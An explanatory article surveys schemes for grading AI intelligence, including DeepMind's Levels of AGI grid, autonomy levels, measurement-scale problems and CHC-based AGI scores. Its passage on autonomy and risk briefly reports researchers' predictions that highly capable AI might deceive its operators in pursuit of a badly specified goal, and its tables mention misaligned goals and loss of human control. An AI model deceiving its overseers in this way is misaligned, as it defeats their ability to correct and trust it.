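# Scales for Grading the Intelligence of AI Systems and Their Use in Public Debate

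## What it means to grade the intelligence of an AI system

A grading scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that sorts AI systems into ordered levels, or scores them, by how intelligent they are. People have compared machines with human minds since the first computers, mostly informally. Since 2023, AI laboratories, academics and international bodies have published explicit schemes, and their labels now appear in company announcements, news reports and policy papers.

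Most people encounter the subject as a scale with three levels. Narrow AI does one task or a few. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds people across nearly all of them. The blog Wait But Why (2015) gave the popular version, in which narrow AI plans driving routes or plays chess, AGI is at least as capable as a human "across the board", and ASI is "way smarter than any human".

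### Where the words came from

The highest level of machine intelligence was named before the lower ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". He had sketched a rougher scale in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), with 1978 as his guess for when machines would reach all of its levels. He wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and adding a small percentage to that price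 would buy "the baby Newton and better".

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. He had in mind machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, and added that they need not be conscious.

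Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel dates it to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives and chose Legg's suggestion, though he didn't love it. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using, but it already had another meaning in the philosophy of mind. It also implied that existing systems were weak, though the chess computer Deep Blue was plainly a strong player. Kurzweil avoided that implication by contrasting strong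 AI with "narrow AI", which is now the usual name for the lowest level.

Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' term for the general ability behind IQ scores. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological literature, which defines it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its present sense in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom used this breadth requirement to exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation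 with "the scientific community". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, which brought the term into use well beyond philosophy.

### Two quantities on one ladder

Of the three rungs, "narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can do, while "super" describes how well it does them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate these as generality (breadth) and performance (depth). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", and performance is how a system compares with human-level performance on a given task.

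A pocket calculator shows why the separation matters. It does arithmetic better than any person but does nothing else, so it sits on the bottom rung despite its superhuman performance. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were the reverse. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as general though "barely articulate", and the ladder has no obvious place for them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI arrived with these models, because a system that handles language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. The blog's definition requires human ability across the board, and the models were far from meeting it. People who agree on every fact about a system can therefore disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas also finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean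 superintelligence.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd classifies AI systems by how general and how strong they are. A bad chess program is narrow and weak, Deep Blue is narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is perhaps general and weak. AGI and superintelligence are both general and strong. Todd treats generality and strength as continuous, so someone has to choose where to draw any dividing line.

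Performance and generality are not fully independent, though, at least as Morris and colleagues define them. As the performance threshold rises, a system reaches it on fewer tasks. The same chatbot may be general at a beginner's level and narrow at an expert's, so describing it as general or narrow requires specifying a level of performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for allowing only two levels of generality, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

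### The four choices behind every grade

Anyone who grades AI systems has to decide what to measure, whom to compare the systems with, how to combine the results, and where to draw the lines between levels. Even a one-sentence definition reflects all four decisions, though sometimes vaguely. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR's *AGI* quotes, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which humans.

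| Definition | What it covers | Compared with | How much must pass | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | All of them | Far surpasses |
| AGI (Gubrud) | Industrial and military operations | The human brain | Essentially any phase | Rivals or surpasses |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Fields of thought, social skills included | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
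| AGI (OpenAI's charter, in METR's survey) | Economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | Most of it | Outperforms |

Measurement usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. A model's score means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, report that experts in the relevant fields score about 70% on GPQA Diamond, against 85–88% for the best models at the time of writing. These scores support a claim only about those questions and those experts, and do not show that the models surpass scientists at science. Romero and colleagues warn that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled.

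The choice of comparison group matters most when the result is a percentile, the percentage of that group that a system outperforms. A system that answers 60 out of 100 chemistry questions correctly might be at the 95th percentile of all adults but the 20th percentile of chemists. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, a harder standard for most kinds of work.

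It also matters whether a test measures the model alone or together with its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people use and its parts are often hard to separate. They concede that, awkwardly, the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

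The ranking of AI systems can depend on how their test results are combined. If an imaginary System A scores 95, 95 and 20 on three tests and System B scores 65 on all three, A has the higher average (70 to 65) but B has the higher minimum (65 to 20). Neither rule is a mistake. The average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, and the minimum does not. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, a single ranking of capability may not exist. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting a cognitive profile, which gives a separate result for each of ten mental abilities and no overall total.

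Most schemes draw an important line at the human level. Goertzel, whom Musser interviewed, calls that level "an arbitrary point". Todd defends the line on the grounds that an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can would act more like an addition to the workforce and could do AI research itself. These positions are compatible, since the human level might matter to economies even though nothing about machines makes it special. But Todd also accepts that a system could transform society by being extraordinarily good at science while unable to do most other jobs. A line at human-level generality would miss such a system.

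### Order, distance and "57% of the way"

Grades are often numbers, and the type of scale determines which arithmetic on them is meaningful. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out a classification of scales in 1946, which Perrier applies to AI. An ordinal scale gives only order. For example, a leaderboard shows that model A ranks above model B, but not by how much. An interval scale has equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as that between 70 and 80. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as training time does, so "twice as much" makes sense.

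Stevens's types of scale differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the information. An ordinal scale allows any increasing function. An interval scale allows only *ax* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only *ax*, again with *a* greater than zero.

Now take the statement that a system is 57% of the way to AGI. The figure echoes a 2025 score for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test where, as Todd reports, 100% represents the human level. "Of the way" is a claim about distance. If *x* is the system's position, *s* the start and *g* the position of AGI, it means that

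(*x* − *s*) / (*g* − *s*) = 0.57

On an interval scale, this fraction stays the same under every permitted renumbering because *a* and *b* cancel out, but on an ordinal scale it can change. If the start is 0 and AGI is 1, squaring every score keeps all systems in the same order but turns 57% into 32%. Taking square roots instead turns it into 75%. If the scores convey only order, there is no reason to prefer one of these figures to another. The claim therefore needs equal steps and a meaningful starting point. Even then, it would be about ability rather than time, since the remaining 43 points could take longer than the first 57, or much less time. On his 1962 ladder, for example, Good expected the step from lizard to baby to be enormously expensive and the step from baby to Newton to be cheap.

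Percentiles have the same weakness. If ability follows the bell curve that IQ scores assume, a ten-point gain from the 89th to the 99th percentile covers more than four times as many standard deviations as a ten-point gain from the 50th to the 60th.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), on statistics in the study of human–computer interaction, sides with critics who hold that averaging ordinal data cannot produce interval values. That dispute has lasted nearly a century. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rates the demands of test questions from 0 to 5, appeals to the common practice of treating ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. That practice is convenient, but the steps between levels may still be unequal.

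Romero and colleagues try to design a scale with equal steps. They set the difficulty of a question at *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With *B* at 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. Each step makes a correct answer rarer by the same factor, so the steps are equal only in rarity among people. Nobody has tested the world's population, so a language model estimates *p* from smaller samples.

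### Why people want grades

One use of grading is to set goals. Several AI companies say they intend to build AGI, and Musser credits the term with steering trillions of dollars in investment. A company that aims to build AGI, or announces that AGI may have arrived, as OpenAI did in September 2026, needs to say what would count as success. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* objects to making AGI the goal.

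Another use is prediction. A forecast needs an event that people will recognise when it happens, and "AGI" is a poor choice because its definitions differ so much. Todd prefers narrower milestones, and gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029.

People also use grades to judge risk. Perrier argues that regulators and auditors need standard measures, and that validated ones could help set levels of oversight or licensing thresholds. Romero and colleagues think comparing AI systems with people is especially useful to policymakers and the public, who already have a sense of what humans can do. But an overall grade is only a rough guide to any particular danger. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks of AGI, and notes that systems short of AGI could pose some of them to a lesser degree.

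These uses do not all require the same kind of scale. A company or regulator that wants to know whether a system has crossed a threshold needs only a scale that ranks systems, while anyone who wants to say how fast AI is approaching that threshold needs one that also measures how far apart they are.

The main rival schemes grade AI by the share of people it outperforms, by tests of human mental abilities, by how well it learns, or by the work it can do. Some researchers reject any single scale. Researchers disagree about whether one grade can represent uneven abilities, and about which people, tools and test conditions make a comparison fair. Another dispute is whether labels such as "PhD-level" and "AGI" inform or mislead the public, forecasters and lawmakers.

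## Levels based on how many people a system outperforms

One way to grade an AI system is by how many people it outperforms and on how wide a range of tasks. The best-known scheme of this kind is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind posted in November 2023. They hoped that, like the levels of driving automation, it would give people common terms for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. It appeared as a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2024 and was last revised in September 2025.

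### From nine definitions to six principles

Morris and colleagues start with nine earlier definitions of AGI or closely related concepts and draw from them six principles they think any definition should satisfy.

Morris and colleagues want a definition to describe what a system can do, regardless of how it works. Three of the nine definitions they review do not meet this requirement. In Alan Turing's test, a person judges from a text conversation whether the other party is a human or a machine. Modern language models pass some versions of it, and in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" has to understand and be a mind, but scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Gubrud's 1997 definition compares AI with the brain's complexity and speed, yet today's language models perform well without learning as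 people do. Morris and colleagues conclude that a machine's abilities are easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matter more for its effects on the world.

A definition should also cover both generality and performance. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models are already AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential, but reply that it does not yet make a model AGI if the model's code or mathematics is not reliably correct.

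The tasks should be mental ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tests of AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. That requires a robot body, and robotics lags behind other AI. Morris and colleagues count physical skills as adding to a system's generality but don't require them, though they accept that a system may need a body to learn some mental tasks. They do require metacognition, which for them includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Developers can't prepare a system for every use, so a general system has to be able to learn.

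The fourth principle is to judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which seems to imply that the system must be doing the work. Legal, ethical or social obstacles might keep people from giving a system a job it could do. If AGI meant replacing a certain share of workers, its arrival would depend partly on those obstacles.

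The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, a property researchers call ecological validity. Tests that are easy to score automatically may miss the skills people care about most. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like that this task is complex and has many steps, but think that rewarding profit alone could encourage an AI to behave badly. They also want to count social and artistic value.

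Finally, they want a series of levels instead of a single threshold, so that rival definitions can coexist. On their scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI corresponds to "Emerging AGI", those of Legg, Suleyman and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan best match "Competent AGI", and OpenAI's is closer to "Exceptional AGI". Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different levels in mind.

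Judging systems by their potential is hard to reconcile with testing them realistically. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, as "Expert" in theory, but say it may be only "Competent" in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best images. They conclude that tests should approximate deployed performance rather than ideal performance. This leaves unclear whether a system's "potential" means what a skilled user or an ordinary user can get from it.

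### The grid

The scheme has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
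| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models for short essays and simple coding | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
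| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (ASI) |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until the authors renamed it. In Levels 2 to 4, "skilled adults" means adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

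A general system's level is the highest one it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks but may be far better at some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They recommend that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks so that users and policymakers know how uneven its abilities are.

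Morris and colleagues list language models as Competent Narrow AI for only a few tasks, and also as Emerging AGI. This double listing is easy to misreport. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* instead describes Morris and colleagues as placing current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI. Part of the confusion comes from the labels, since "Emerging AGI" could mean an early kind of AGI or something that is not AGI yet.

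"Levels of AGI" calls its placements approximate, and some don't follow its own standards. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system makes better images than most people can draw, but the standard for Expert is the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which presumably means people who can draw. Percentiles alone would put a calculator at Level 5, but the paper puts it at Level 0 because it isn't AI, so Level 0 reflects what kind of system something is rather than how well it performs.

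Levels based on percentiles also cannot rise once a system outperforms everyone at a task, even if the system keeps improving. Morris and colleagues expect that superintelligent systems might do things that no person can do, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. A system that did any of these things even poorly would outperform 100% of humans.

In *From AGI to ASI*, another DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher threshold for superintelligence. A system must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, whereas the grid requires it to outperform each individual. They chose groups because an AI can run as millions of copies at once, and they wanted to avoid having to decide what counts as one system. As an example, the researchers imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem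 for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology so that the experts can't win by building an ASI themselves. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so even the same researchers use "ASI" for two quite different thresholds.

### Autonomy and risk

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, because a capable system does not have to act alone. Its six levels describe the role an AI plays alongside a person.

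| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI likely to make it workable | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | The person is in control and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
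| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | The AI acts by itself | An independent personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misaligned goals, concentration of power |

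"Levels of AGI" says that capabilities "unlock" autonomy levels but do not determine them. Someone with a fully self-driving car might still drive it manually for pleasure, or because a licensing exam requires it. Narrow systems usually need higher performance than general ones to unlock the same role. For example, an Emerging AGI can work as a consultant, while a narrow system probably has to reach the Expert level. This is because a general system is likely to be uneven, and people can use it for the things it does well.

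Later researchers have separated autonomy from capability more sharply. In a 2025 proposal summarised in *Defining AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose how independent a system is whatever its abilities. They therefore grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give examples that support the distinction in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They rate Waymo's self-driving cars as more autonomous but less general than the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The cars are at the fourth of five levels for autonomy and the second of five for generality, while Claude is at the third level on both.

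Morris and colleagues associate different performance levels with different risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from people misusing AI, deliberately or accidentally. At Expert AGI, they expect fewer problems from AI mistakes, but also economic disruption as AI becomes able to replace workers in more industries. They think existential risks are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators on many tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They also mention that international instability could result if the first country to build an ASI gains a large military advantage.

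These links are predictions, and Morris and colleagues say that a fuller analysis of the risks at each level is still needed. The overall level can also hide a danger, because it depends on what a system can do on most tasks, while one dangerous skill may be enough to cause serious harm. Morris and colleagues warn, for example, about an AI that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning. In a real case from computer security, Genewein and colleagues report that an AI system found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that could let a user gain unauthorised powers over a computer. It also drafted patches for them. Yet Genewein and colleagues do not think that current models have reached even Competent AGI, so a regulator who looked only at the overall level would miss this ability.

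Morris and colleagues suggest that an AGI test could connect the levels to particular dangers by including the capabilities Anthropic uses to set its AI Safety Levels, which prescribe stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. They lean towards testing for dangerous skills because most of these also have good uses, but they admit that a public test could help malicious people train systems to be better at these skills.

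### How many tasks are "most"?

To place a general system on the grid, a grader needs a list of tasks and a rule for what share of them counts as "most". Morris and colleagues leave both open. The rule can be written out as follows. Let *s*(*p*) be the share of tasks on which a system reaches at least the *p*th percentile of skilled adults, and let *q* be the share that counts as most. The system earns a level with threshold *p* if

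*s*(*p*) ≥ *q*

and its grade is the highest level that it earns.

A hypothetical system beats an unskilled person on all 100 tasks in a test. It reaches the 50th percentile on 80 of them, the 90th on 45 and the 99th on 30. The system is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but only Emerging if it means at least 90%.

Changing the list of tasks can change the grade just as much. The testers might add 70 tasks on which the system falls below the 50th percentile. Or they might keep the original list but split each of the 30 tasks the system does best into five smaller ones, for example by replacing "mathematics" with algebra, geometry and so on. Splitting the tasks would produce a list of 220, and the system would be at the 99th percentile on 150 of them.

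| Task list | 50th percentile or above | 90th or above | 99th or above | Grade if "most" is over half | Grade if "most" is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | 80% | 45% | 30% | Competent | Emerging |
| 70 weak tasks added | 47% | 26% | 18% | Emerging | Emerging |
| 30 best tasks split into five | 91% | 75% | 68% | Exceptional | Competent |

The same system is graded Emerging, Competent or Exceptional depending on how finely someone divides up human abilities, and there is no natural unit for dividing them. The differences in grade do not come from the percentiles or the quality of the testing.

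Morris and colleagues give three different indications of the share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They write that a system that passes the majority of a future AGI benchmark at some level, including new tasks that testers add, can be assumed to have that level for practical purposes. Shortly afterwards they say that the required share will probably be "a very high percentage" but less than 100%, since people too are inconsistent across tasks. They also write that identifying tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Taken literally, this last test means that the invented system would not reach the Competent level if ordinary people can do its 20 weak tasks. Morris and colleagues describe the right share as an open research question and leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill,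 should be compulsory.

Even with more levels of generality, a grader would still need a list of domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has five levels. A system at the first level masters one task, such as a single game, and one at the second masters a group of related tasks, such as board games. A third-level system works across several different domains, a fourth-level system across the majority of human cognitive domains, and a fifth-level system across all of them. These levels are more detailed than "narrow" and "general", and "majority" is clearer than "most". But the scale is coarse for language models, since they place both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the third level.

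### Why the scheme has no test

Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark should measure but did not offer one, because they thought that designing it would be immensely complex and should involve many organisations and disciplines.

They expect it to cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding, creativity and the ability to learn. It should include open-ended and interactive tasks, even though these are hard to score. Tests from human psychology might contribute, but researchers would first have to check that they measure the same thing in a machine. Nobody can list every task that a general intelligence might do, so the authors want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks. This would make it harder for developers to train systems to the test, but a system could also lose its level when the list grew. (The cognitive profile that Burnell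 and colleagues proposed in 2026 does not fill the gap, since it gives no overall level.)

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the paper usefully clarified a term that too many people used without thinking about what they meant. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris says that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition". The definition is empirical in that it concerns what systems can be observed to do, but no observation can settle whether a system is Competent AGI until someone chooses the tasks and the share.

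### Where the models of 2026 fall

The September 2025 revision did not regrade any systems. Its discussion of chatbots is still dated September 2023 and still uses ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as examples. Todd notes that the paper puts AI at Emerging AGI "even in its 2025 update", but that rating is carried over from 2023, so it is not evidence about newer models.

In a more recent judgement from DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI on the grid, and write that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They do not give percentiles or say which tasks the models fail.

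DeepMind's public statements support the same conclusion without using the grid. In February 2026, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AGI was still five to eight years off, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He mentioned models' uneven abilities, weak long-term planning and failure to keep learning after release. The last is close to the grid's requirement that a general system be able to learn new skills. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the company was describing AGI as close.

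Outside DeepMind, Todd applied the grid to the models of early 2026 and also concluded that they were Emerging, not yet Competent. He rated them superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at coding tasks of several hours and at scientific questions with known answers. But he thought they were worse than almost everyone at managing projects that take more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from experience over long periods. These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and some quickly became outdated. Later that year, for example, Genewein and colleagues cited an AI-driven conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

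If these judgements are right, the Emerging AGI cell now covers a very wide range of systems. It contains the chatbots of 2023, which were unreliable at mathematics, and the models behind the 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list. Those results include a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. The grid defines this level as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, which is a poor description of a system that does research-level mathematics. A grader who used a list of mainly desk work, and required only a simple majority of tasks, might well put the same models at Competent or higher.

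In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI", but it used Forrester's own scale. Much of its evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games on which earlier models had scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved the model's memory, and it wrote its own software tools while playing. Forrester concedes that Astra loses what it learns when the session ends. Forrester does not compare Astra with any percentile of skilled adults, and its "competent" stage, the first of four, requires effective work only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. DeepMind's Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so Astra could meet Forrester's standard and still fall well short of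 DeepMind's.

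## Scores based on tests of human mental abilities

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks an AGI test should include. Psychologists have a possible answer, because they have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them. Several groups have used psychologists' lists of abilities and tests to grade AI.

### How psychologists divide up intelligence

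The most influential list of mental abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three layers. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems or processing what one sees are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, are at the bottom.

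Psychologists found these layers through factor analysis. They give a large group of people many different tests and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. People who know many words also tend to know many facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at folding them too. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could produce this pattern. It assumes that a person's standardised score on test *j* is a weighted sum:

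*z<sub>j</sub>* = *λ*<sub>*j*1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>*j*2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *e<sub>j</sub>*

Each *f* is the person's level on one factor. Each *λ*, or loading, is how much the test depends on that factor, and *e<sub>j</sub>* covers luck and anything specific to the test. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a test of facts with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce the correlations they observed, then name each factor after what its tests have in common.

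Charles Spearman began this work in 1904, when he noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed a single general factor, *g*. Cattell later split it into "fluid" ability, for solving new problems, and "crystallised" ability, for using what one has learned. Horn added more factors, including memory, vision, hearing and speed. In 1993, Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results, which produced the theory's three layers. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory at least loosely, though some psychologists criticise it.

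Factor analysis works only on differences between people. An ability that everyone had to exactly the same degree would not show up as a factor, however important it was, and a machine might lack such an ability.

### Where the 57% comes from

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned CHC theory into a score for AI. Its 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

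The standard is what one well-educated person can do, rather than the combined knowledge of all such people. It leaves out physical skills and specialised job skills, so a high score does not directly predict that AI will replace workers. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which is a higher bar than "well-educated" suggests, and many people with university degrees would presumably fall short.

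The score gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 | Working out hidden rules |
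| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 | Making up facts; some tests of fluency |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a cube | 0 | 4 | Reasoning about images, scanning them, half of perception |
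| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds, part of voice |
| Speed | Copy out text for 60 seconds | 3 | 3 | Seven of the ten speed tests |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** | |

Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for 13 points of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4. Another 10 points came from seeing and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 in the comparison could do neither. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

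The test by Hendrycks and colleagues consists of task descriptions with examples, and a person judges whether an AI can do each task. Existing datasets help, but a good score on one of them usually isn't enough to earn the points. The definition can therefore outlast any particular benchmark, and graders can reword questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. The disadvantage is that graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will publish different totals for the same model, and they leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable.

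The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but admit that other choices could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%. The skills within the ten abilities have unequal weights, with four points for avoiding made-up facts and one for planning.

"A Definition of AGI" warns that its total score "could be misleading". A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. The paper compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but its total is the sum of the parts. It recommends publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

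Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a whole codebase or a long conversation each time it answers. This takes a lot of computation, and they think it will fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. A model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool, but that gives it no memory of its own experiences. People who mistake these workarounds for real abilities may misjudge how close AGI is.

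The 57% score is now old, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would almost certainly score higher on vision, judging by other tests. Memory scores are harder to predict. Forrester observed that GPT-6 Astra loses what it learns when a session ends, so a strict grader would probably still give it little or nothing for storage. A more lenient grader might give some credit to a product that saves notes about its users and reads them later.

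### DeepMind's profile

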